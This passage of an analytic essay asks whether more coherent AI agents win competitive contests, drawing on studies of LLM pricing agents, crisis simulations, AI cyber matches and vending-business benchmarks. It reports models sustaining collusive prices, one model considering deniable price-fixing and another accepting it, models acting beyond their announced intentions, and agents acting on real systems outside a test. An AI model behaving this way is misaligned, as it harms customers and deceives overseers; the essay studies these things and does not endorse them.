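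This advantage largely disappeared when a language model faced full-information learners, but Bichler and colleagues base that finding on the history seller, so it isn't direct evidence about the summary seller. One full-information algorithm, called coin betting, kept its price a step or two below the history seller's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. Against another, the history seller earned 46% of the profit in an illustrative run of 100 periods, and about 35% near the end. Against a third, the history seller earned the larger share, but at nearly competitive prices.

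A simple rule reproduces much of what the summary seller did. Without any model of the rival, it mostly repeats its recent prices, shifts toward those that have been profitable, and rarely tries higher ones. Bichler and colleagues replaced the summary seller with this rule in 70 simulated markets, and it came closer to the language model's final prices than any other mechanism they tried. They also found that certain fixed sequences of rival prices can make the rule fall steadily further behind the best single price. If the language model shares this weakness, a rival designed to exploit it could beat a seller that did well against all four standard learners, much as the ring attack beat KataGo.

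When each deployment played against copies of itself, the summary sellers' prices fell to the competitive region and the history sellers' prices stayed high. Customers kept 95% of the gains from trade with the summary sellers and 15% with the history sellers. To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed the history seller's features in a different market, where the two products differ and the cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. They ran each version five times.

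Prices stayed near the monopoly level when the model had to choose from a fixed list or return probabilities. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved the markup over the Nash equilibrium price. When all these changes were combined with less frequent decisions, prices rose only 13% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Single runs varied widely, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the information the model received about past prices clearly mattered more than the form of its answer.

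The information the model received also changed the notes it wrote for itself. When it had a full record and could see rival prices, 96 to 99% of its notes discussed the rival, for instance how to avoid a price war, compared with 3 to 6% when it had only summaries and rival prices were hidden. The notes may not reflect how the model chose its prices, but here they changed along with the prices.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports exploratory experiments in which copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than Gemini, also priced above the one-shot equilibrium without any training for the task.

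### Anchors and harvesters

Markets with two different language-model sellers produced another kind of cycle, which Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. One seller holds a high price or keeps returning to it, and the other charges slightly less and takes the customers. All of these results come from single runs of 300 periods, so they show that these patterns can occur but not how common they are.

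In one run, a history seller faced a summary seller that made a decision every period but couldn't see its rival's price. The summary seller learned from its own sales that high prices worked as long as the history seller's were higher. The history seller sometimes undercut it to win back customers, then returned to a high price. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, and the summary seller took 71% of the profit.

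When both sellers could see each other's prices, the price cycles narrowed. In the last 100 periods, the history seller always charged the maximum of 0.36. The summary seller matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less. It got half the customers when it matched and all of them when it undercut, so it earned about two thirds of the profit.

The history seller earned about 87 per period even though its rival seems to have exploited it, which in a zero-sum game would have meant a loss. It would have earned at most 13 if both sellers had charged the same competitive price, so it did better than it would have if its rival had driven prices down.

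Which seller took more of the profit varied between runs. When a history seller competed against a version of itself that read summaries, the summary version took 86% of the profit if it could see its rival's price. If it couldn't, the history seller took 75%. When the visible-price run was repeated with another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the history seller took 96% with reasoning on, and the two sellers split the profit equally with reasoning off. Each setup was run only once, so some of these reversals may be luck.

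### Cycles of prices and cycles of strategies

One way to distinguish a price cycle from a league cycle is to stop changing the agents and let them keep playing. Two firms that follow Maskin and Tirole's rule will keep undercutting and resetting prices, because their cycle consists of actions within one interaction. A league cycle consists of changes from one strategy to another, so it stops. For example, an agent that always plays rock will lose every match against one that always plays paper, until someone trains or selects a new agent. A price cycle also needs only one strategy, which both firms can share, whereas a league cycle needs at least three.

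The distinction depends on what counts as a strategy. If Overture's advertisers had been required to fix their bids for a year, the best replies would still have formed a cycle, but each step would have required a new strategy. The bidding software went through the whole cycle while following a single strategy. Selection acts on whatever owners keep or replace, which will usually be the whole program.

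Coherent agents can produce either kind of cycle, as Maskin and Tirole's firms and the three rock-paper-scissors players with different beliefs show. The language-model sellers are harder to classify, because Bichler and colleagues don't claim that the sellers responded optimally to each other. They note that a seller might have gained by deviating even when prices were stable.

A strategy cycle can allow several specialists to survive, but prices can cycle even when selection has left only one pricing rule. Undercutters and resetters also coexist without a strategy cycle, because each does best when the other is common. An observer therefore can't tell from price cycles alone how many kinds of agent have survived or whether any of them is exploitable.

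As with the two firms choosing their output, the outcome depends on which competitors the selection rule compares. An investor who copies the more profitable seller within one market ends up with two undercutters that earn nothing, while an investor who compares average profits across many markets keeps both pricing rules.

Designers can select too, by tuning their algorithms. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), which studied learning agents in traffic, suggests that designers who each tuned a Q-learner for their own profit would avoid the settings that allow cycles. High-priced cycles would then be evidence that the designers had colluded. But in the e-commerce study, sellers could start a cycle just by buying a tool that resets prices, which is a more innocent explanation.

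An owner who selects a pricing system for its profits also selects the data the system uses and how often it sets prices. The summary seller and the history seller ran on the same Gemini model, so if one drove the other out of a market, the reason couldn't be a more coherent underlying model.

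## Conflicts whose rules can change

A seller that loses a price war can usually charge a different price the next day. An army, or a company under cyberattack, may not get a second chance, and its opponent may bring a weapon that nobody has used before. Leagues exclude both possibilities. Their agents choose from a fixed set of moves, play as many rematches as the developers will pay for, return intact after every loss, and never have to deal with outsiders.

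### New moves

Some people play rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, while paper covers it and wins. Against a player who picks rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, the well earns (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3 per round. The equal mixture, which had an exploitability of 0, becomes exploitable as soon as an opponent thinks of the well, even though the scores for the old moves haven't changed. Rock also becomes pointless, because the well scores at least as high against every move. In the new equilibrium, players mix paper, scissors and the well equally, and these three form a new strategy cycle.

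*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) examines games in which players discover moves as they play. Players who know only some of the moves may seem to reach an equilibrium, but they can then discover a new move through their own play and have a reason to switch. Their behaviour therefore settles only once they stop discovering moves.

So an agent's low exploitability in a league holds only against the moves that the league allows, and a spinning top has no fixed tip if players can keep adding moves. Coherence alone doesn't protect an agent from moves it hasn't thought of, because an expected-utility maximizer can only weigh possibilities it has considered. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research into AI agents that acted on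 real systems outside the test they were taking, so players may not even stay within a game's rules.

### When a loss is final

A mixed strategy's guarantee is an average over many games. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability for 900 rounds can expect about 300 wins, 300 losses and 300 ties, whatever the opponent does. In any single round, the chance of losing is one in three. If a loss destroys the player, the chance of surviving ten rounds is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. The mixture may still be the best way to play, since no opponent can raise the risk above one in three. But a player who can avoid the game should stay out of it, and an exploitability of 0 does not show this.

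Smaller risks add up too. With a 10% chance of ruin in each contest, the chance of surviving twenty contests is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Suppose a bold specialist beats nine opponents in ten but loses to the tenth, which has the right counter. A cautious generalist draws more often and rarely loses. The table uses the same scoring DeepMind used for AlphaStar's games, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

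| | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average score | Chance of surviving 20 contests if losses are final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold specialist | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.80 | 12% |
| Cautious generalist | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.68 | 67% |

A league that kept the agent with the higher score would keep the specialist. But if a single loss eliminates an agent, the generalist is more than five times as likely as the specialist to survive twenty contests.

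Final losses don't always favour caution, because an owner can run many copies of an AI system. If the copies meet opponents separately, each contest destroys about 10% of the specialists and 2% of the generalists. The specialists still multiply faster if each survivor earns enough to fund at least about 9% more copies than a surviving generalist does (0.98/0.90 ≈ 1.09). But if all the copies meet the counter at once, they fail together, like Kuhle's rational firms, and the 12% applies to the whole line.

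Specialists are also safer when rematches are rare. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times and the researchers who attacked KataGo could keep playing until they found a strategy that worked. An opponent with only one attempt has to guess the weakness, unless it can practise on a copy of the system first. So a badly exploitable agent may last a long time where contests are rare, then lose everything in a single defeat.

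None of this selects directly for coherence. As with the Kelly rule, a coherent agent could choose either strategy, depending on how much it values survival.

### A third player

Outsiders can change who survives a conflict even when the participants' strategies stay the same. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyses duels with three participants. Suppose A always hits, B hits 80% of the time and C hits 50%, and a randomly chosen survivor shoots each turn. In two-player duels, A beats B 56% of the time and C 67%, while B beats C 62%. This ranks A first, B second and C third, with no cycle.

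When all three play, each does best to shoot at the better of the other two, so B and C aim at A, and A aims at B. A's chance of being the last survivor is then 29%, B's is 35% and C's is 36%. A league that only matched agents in pairs would rank them in the reverse order. In a real conflict, outsiders may likewise join forces against the strongest side, or supply the weaker one.

### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

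The war in Ukraine offers a test of whether opponents go round in circles outside games. Both armies use small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Many rely on radio, which jammers can block. A fibre-optic drone instead trails a thin cable that carries the signal, so jamming doesn't affect it. In a strategy cycle, armies would switch from jamming to some defence against fibre-optic drones, and plain radio drones would then come back. News reports give roughly this sequence:

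- **2022:** At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, fibre-optic drones appear only sporadically, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet.
- **Mid-2023:** Ukrainian troops have handheld jammers and jamming equipment on tanks, as photographs in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* show.
- **2024:** Fibre-optic drones come into active use. UNITED24 Media reports a sighting of a Russian model in August.
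- **2025:** They reach the Ukrainian jamming officer whom Euromaidan Press interviewed. By August, most systems combine the cable with a radio backup, Euromaidan Press (2025) reports, because other drones can cut the cable.
- **2026:** Many Russian drones use either fibre or a jam-resistant form of radio called mesh radio, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. Ukrainian engineers are still refining both fibre and radio control, as GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes.

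Other ways to counter jamming make the drone less dependent on its pilot. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose carefully tuned device became obsolete within three months. The team's later system navigates optically when jammers block radio and satellite signals. Russia's Lancet munitions can recognize targets by themselves in the last phase of flight, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). The Atlantic Council lists shotguns, barriers, radar and acoustic sensors as defences against fibre-optic drones, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Ukraine uses nets against them.

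Old ideas return. *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) points out that wire-guided weapons are older than fibre-optic drones. Nets and shotguns are older still. Mesh radio also brings back radio control after the move to cable, but in a new form that resists the jamming that worked against ordinary radio. Armies also keep older methods alongside newer ones, as the radio backups show. This looks more like open-ended change, with measures accumulating, than a closed cycle.

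The evidence is thin, though. Several of the reports come from Ukrainian outlets, and their dates show when a measure appeared but not how widely armies used it. Also, no one has tested the equipment of 2023 against the equipment of 2026, whereas DeepMind could play frozen copies of its agents against each other.

If the pattern is open-ended, practice against past opponents is less useful than in a league. Kumar and colleagues reduced cycles in Core War by training new programs against old champions, but the game's rules never changed. In Ukraine, an archive of past drones and jammers would still be useful because both sides keep using old methods, but it wouldn't include the next new method. An army may gain more from replacing its designs quickly than from finding a robust one. It may also win through greater numbers. GIS Reports describes Russia as slower to innovate but able to deploy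 proven ideas in volume.

Some of the league's other conditions hold for drones but not for the people and states that use them. Ukraine's forces went through about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. That allows many rematches, and no single lost drone is decisive, but a state that loses the war may not get a rematch. Outside suppliers could also deprive Russia of moves that Ukraine has struggled to counter, because Russia's fibre and mesh modems both came from China, Euromaidan Press reports.

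### Language models in simulated crises

Even a small change in the rules can change who wins. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action that didn't have to match its announcement. Only some scenarios had a deadline. The table leaves out three games in which a model played itself.

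| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 |
| Claude against GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 |
| Gemini against GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 |

Neither column contains a cycle. Without a deadline, the order from first to last is Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.2. With a deadline, it is GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini. But combining the columns produces a cycle, because Gemini beat GPT-5.2 without a deadline, GPT-5.2 beat Claude with one, and Claude beat Gemini in both. In a real conflict, where nobody sorts the results by the rules in force, we could easily mistake a change of rules for a strategy cycle.

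The samples are very small, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the reversal.

The models were also poor at finding counter-strategies. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents had a record of this pattern but failed to adapt. Similarly, rivals that had seen GPT-5.2 hold back kept expecting restraint as a deadline approached, and some lost when it suddenly escalated. Such habits might not last in a league, where a learning algorithm would have thousands of games to find a counter-strategy.

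GPT-5.2 and Claude did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. This measures honesty more than coherence, since an agent can bluff in pursuit of one consistent goal. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines is also ambiguous. An agent whose only goal is to win might wait while it has time and gamble when it is about to lose. Payne suspects instead that training gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that time pressure can override.

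In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) changed one rule at a time. Four models played 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs had the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma, with attacking in place of defecting.

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
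| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 42.5% |

All versions had a limit of ten rounds, so in the third row only the players' knowledge of the limit changed. A coherent player might well respond to that knowledge. Attacking is always better in a known last round, so both players should expect an attack then, which makes it better to attack in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Yet these games averaged 1.7 peaceful rounds before the attack, so the models didn't follow this reasoning all the way. The basic version can't show much about counter-strategies, because nearly all its attacks came in the first round, before either player had seen the other act.

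In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that students had received in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of first-round decisions, but only 16–33% in the second round, when they also agreed less with one another. Some of the drop may be because a wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had no second round. The study compares different players' choices, so it doesn't show whether any one player was consistent.

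*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) compared the answers each model gave to the same crisis. All five models, which are now old, gave answers that differed in meaning as well as wording. The answers varied less when the models had to respond to a specific incident. A coherent agent may also choose differently each time, either because it is indifferent between two options or because it wants to be unpredictable.

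### AI attackers and defenders

In computer security, defenders can remove an attacker's moves during the contest by repairing the flaws those moves rely on. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams, each made up of one attacking and one defending AI agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each had 15 minutes to break into the other's machine while protecting its own.

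Which side looks stronger depends heavily on the scoring rule. Attackers got in 28.3% of the time, and defenders repaired at least one flaw 54.3% of the time. But defenders succeeded only 23.9% of the time if they also had to keep their services running, and 15.2% if they had to keep every attacker out as well. Under these stricter definitions, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant, though 23 matches may be too few to detect a real difference. Twelve matches were draws, and only three of the eleven wins came from capturing the opponent's data.

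A later study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), gave the defenders more room to prepare. It compared AI attackers on simulated networks with and without an AI defender. Attackers achieved 41–100% of their objectives without a defender, depending on the network, and 0–55% with one. On one network they went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. This comparison shows only the effect of adding a defender, not whether the two sides evolve together toward an equilibrium, as the paper describes. Measuring a cycle would require both sides to keep adapting to each other over many contests.

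The small model alias2-mini specialized in defense. On one set of test networks, it captured no targets as an attacker but protected them as well as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did. On a more complex company network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus did, but then locked itself out and failed to replace stolen passwords. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it took with no defender. Alias Robotics, the company behind alias2-mini, employs several of the researchers in both studies, so an independent test would be useful.

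Explicit strategic analysis may help defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, all teams used the same language model, but some also received advice from a game-theoretic analysis of possible attacks. In one scenario, a team that gave this advice to its defender won 57.1% of matches and lost 28.6%. In another, it won 25% and lost 15%. The advice could improve the defender's choices without making its preferences more coherent.

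## Whether more coherent AI systems win open-ended contests

To tell whether coherence helps AI systems win, we need to know both how coherent each system is and how well it does against the others. Researchers have recently measured each of these in language models, but they use "coherent" to mean several different things, and few models appear in both kinds of study.

### Consistent preferences

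Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and the models could answer only A or B. The researchers put each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for noise. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

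P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with 25% when each pair is settled by a coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes. When they could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities still left many choices unexplained, and in the shared-risk game, too, models often correctly identified the choice with the higher payoff but did not make it.

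Averaging over the two orders in which options are presented can also hide a weakness. A model that always picks the first option would look indifferent between all outcomes, but a trader who controlled the order could repeatedly sell it the same swap. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answered more consistently across different versions of the same question.

One of their results suggests that larger models are less coherent in one respect. As models grew, their choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter divides the value of a payment n months away by 1 + 0.2n. It prefers $1,300 in 15 months to $1,000 in 12, because 1,300/4 = 325 and 1,000/3.4 ≈ 294. A year later, if it still discounts from the present in the same way, it prefers the $1,000, because the $1,300 is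 now worth only 1,300/1.6 ≈ 813 to it. Reversals of this kind cost Laibson's consumer money when the consumer trades with a single trader.

Economists usually test consistency by looking at purchases. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each day. On Monday, apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each basket would have cost only $8 on the other day, so the shopper turned down each one on the day it was cheaper. No utility function that increases with more fruit can explain these choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that involve a chain of several baskets. A common consistency score is the largest share of the budget that can be used when comparing baskets without producing a contradiction. It is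 8/10 = 0.8 for this shopper and 1 for a perfectly consistent one.

Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks of this kind about risk, time, social preferences and food. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that the model's average score was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which gave the model few chances to contradict itself. And if a model as old as GPT-3.5 scores almost the maximum, the test can hardly distinguish between today's competitors.

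A model's consistency also depends on the prompt. *Revealed Rationality* cites Wen (2025), in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results vary with the prompt, model, version and domain.

### Consistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something else. They gave models tasks with known correct answers, usually at least 30 times each, and split the error into two parts:

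error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

In coding tasks, programs were scored by which tests they passed. If an agent passes a given test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to error is therefore p.

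| Chance of passing the test | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The best agent in the table has the highest error-incoherence, yet any customer would choose it. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have a lower error rate than another but higher error-incoherence, because error-incoherence describes the mix of a model's mistakes rather than their number.

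Across science questions, coding and safety tests, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Some of this is because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size, and that trend was noisy.

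Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through unpredictable accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. Their experiments can support only part of this conclusion, because the tasks had clear right answers and, in the researchers' view, no serious mismatch between what developers trained for and what they wanted. The researchers worry that bias would become the main source of error where training rewards the wrong thing.

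This result doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent with scale, since a model can rank outcomes consistently and still make erratic mistakes in pursuing them. Error-incoherence also doesn't detect incoherent preferences. Two rock-paper-scissors players can both maximize expected utility given their beliefs and still differ in error-incoherence. Suppose a round counts as correct if the player wins it, and the opponent always plays paper. A player who always plays rock never wins and has an error-incoherence of 0, while one who chooses by rolling a die wins a third of the time and has an error-incoherence of 1/3.

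### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, an AI company, has language models compete at running simulated businesses. In the single-player version of its Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and its score is its final bank balance. TechFeed reports that one run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The July 2026 round identified the competitors to one another as AI systems but used human pseudonyms to hide which models they were.

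Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test as measuring whether an agent can "stay coherent and run a business profitably" over a long period. Here "coherent" has yet another meaning, which covers things like remembering orders and sticking to a plan. Models had real difficulty with this in the original version of the test. According to Steel.dev, every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. But the score is only the bank balance, so it would be circular to treat it as a measure of coherence and then use it to show that coherence makes money.

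The table shows the finishing orders from four reports on the Arena in 2026.

| Report | Finishing order |
|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 ahead of Claude Fable 5 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400), Claude Opus 5 (about $7,000), Kimi K3 (about $3,200) |

The April result comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), the next two from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the last from TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead puts Opus 5 first in July with $11,182, but TechFeed reports that figure as Opus 5's average over five single-player runs.

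From April to June, GPT-5.5 beat every Claude model it played, and nothing in the results suggests a strategy cycle. But the results are a weak test for one, because the June ranking comes from five runs, these reports include no match between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, and the July round had an entirely new set of models.

Adding rivals changed the ranking. In June, Opus 4.7 held the single-player record but had lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In July, Opus 5 led the single-player leaderboard but came a close second to GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena. The model that is best at running a business alone may therefore not be the best at competing, just as the rank of trading programs depended on the other traders.

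Some of the losses have fairly clear causes. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high from real ones. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, it charged more for a Coke than its competitors and kept the price up after sales stopped. These mistakes look like gullibility, poor bargaining and a failure to learn from sales, none of which requires circular preferences. As Bales argued, an agent can satisfy the axioms and still be defrauded.

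Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, which is closer to what Epoch AI means by losing coherence.

Fable 5 looks less consistent. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered it as a form of "market stabilization" that it could plausibly deny. However, an agent that wanted to make a profit and avoid blame could coherently do both. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in the five June runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. When customers buy the cheapest drink, a seller outside a cartel can undercut its members, so the other models' agreements may have helped GPT-5.5 win. According to Blockchain.News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

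Kimi K3 finished last in the Arena with $3,200, more than six times the $500 starting balance in the single-player test. A league would record this as a loss, but an owner who wanted a profitable machine might keep Kimi K3.

### Shopping agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with language models acting for both buyers and sellers. In the larger version, 100 assistants shopped on behalf of customers among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. An assistant searched, asked about menus and features such as parking, received proposals and paid for one. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the requested items if it met all the customer's needs, and nothing otherwise. The assistant's score was this value minus the price it paid.

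Bansal and colleagues ran each model in its own market five times, so the models didn't compete for the same customers. When the assistants received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the assistants had to search for themselves, they did worse with longer lists of results. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

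A shopper with a stable ranking and unlimited attention could ignore the extra results and lose nothing. All the assistants except Gemini's contacted only a few businesses, and all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. A fast reply gave a business a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than a better offer did. This is an order effect, like the one Mazeika and colleagues averaged out of their preference questions, so a model could score well on their test and still shop badly.

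The bias also changes which traits help sellers succeed. A business agent that replied first could do well with a mediocre offer, whatever its preferences were like.

### Coherence and ability in the same models

Studies of coherence and studies of open-ended contests share a few models, but these show no clear link between coherence and success. GPT-4o is in both *Utility Engineering* and *Magentic Marketplace*, and Sonnet 4 is in both *The Hot Mess of AI* and *Magentic Marketplace*. GPT-4o handled long lists of results much better than Sonnet 4, but the two coherence studies used different measures, so we can't say which model was more coherent.

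Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 family can be compared on error-incoherence and in the same marketplace. Sonnet 4 did fairly well as a shopper, while Qwen3-14B ended some runs before paying and bought too much in others, but Sonnet 4 is also far more capable. Within the Qwen3 family, Hägele and colleagues found nearly the same error-incoherence at every size on a set of difficult science questions, although larger models got more answers right. If a large Qwen3 model beat a small one in business, error-incoherence on such questions would be a poor explanation. Size doesn't explain all the marketplace results either, since the later and smaller Qwen3-4B-2507 did better than Qwen3-14B.

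None of these studies compares systems of equal general ability that differ in coherence. The problem is worst for *Utility Engineering*, which plots coherence against scores on a broad knowledge test and finds that the two rise together. Even if the more coherent models in that study won every contest, they might have won because they knew more. Differences in memory, prompts, reasoning time and willingness to collude could also decide the result.

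Andon Labs' test of one model at two reasoning settings comes closest to a controlled comparison. Opus 4.8 did much better in the single-player business at "High" than at "Max", where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens. Andon Labs suspects that the longer reasoning filled the model's working memory and forced it to condense its records more than twice as often than at "High". Fable 5 performed about the same at every setting, so extra reasoning doesn't hurt every model. By contrast, Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget improved models' accuracy on science questions and, except in Sonnet 4, slightly reduced their error-incoherence.

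A better experiment seems feasible. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning could precisely give an open model a chosen attitude to risk. Researchers could train one copy to apply the same attitude to every decision and another to vary it between decisions. After checking that both still did equally well on general tests, they could enter them in the same market. If the consistent copy earned more against a range of rivals, that would be direct evidence that coherence helps.

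### What customers would pay for

Which commercial AI systems succeed depends on what customers want, and these experiments didn't observe paying customers choosing between systems. Customers presumably care about price, reliability and whether a system follows instructions. A system can have a low price whatever its preferences are. Demand for reliability and instruction-following favors some consistency, though mostly within a single task.

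Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If each message in a 3,000-message run had an independent 0.1% chance of containing a fatal mistake, only about 5% of runs would avoid one (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). A customer choosing a system to run a business for a year would therefore favour one that rarely made such mistakes or could recover from them.

For shorter tasks, customers can get more reliable results without buying a more coherent model. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. Customers can average a system's advice in the same way, but they can't average a payment it has already sent to a fraudulent supplier.

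Rewarding obedience may even favour systems whose choices look incoherent when combined. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found nearly perfect transitivity in its models, but warns that a model's own preferences may not suit a task delegated to it. Suppose two customers can each take $50 for certain or toss a coin for $120. One is cautious and wants the $50, while the other wants the coin toss. A system that does as each asks makes choices that no single strict preference between the two options can explain, but it serves the two customers better than a system that imposes its own attitude to risk.

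Coherence across tasks becomes valuable when one customer's tasks draw on the same money. If a system sells euros for one department in the morning and buys them back for another in the afternoon, the customer pays fees on both trades and holds the same number of euros as before.
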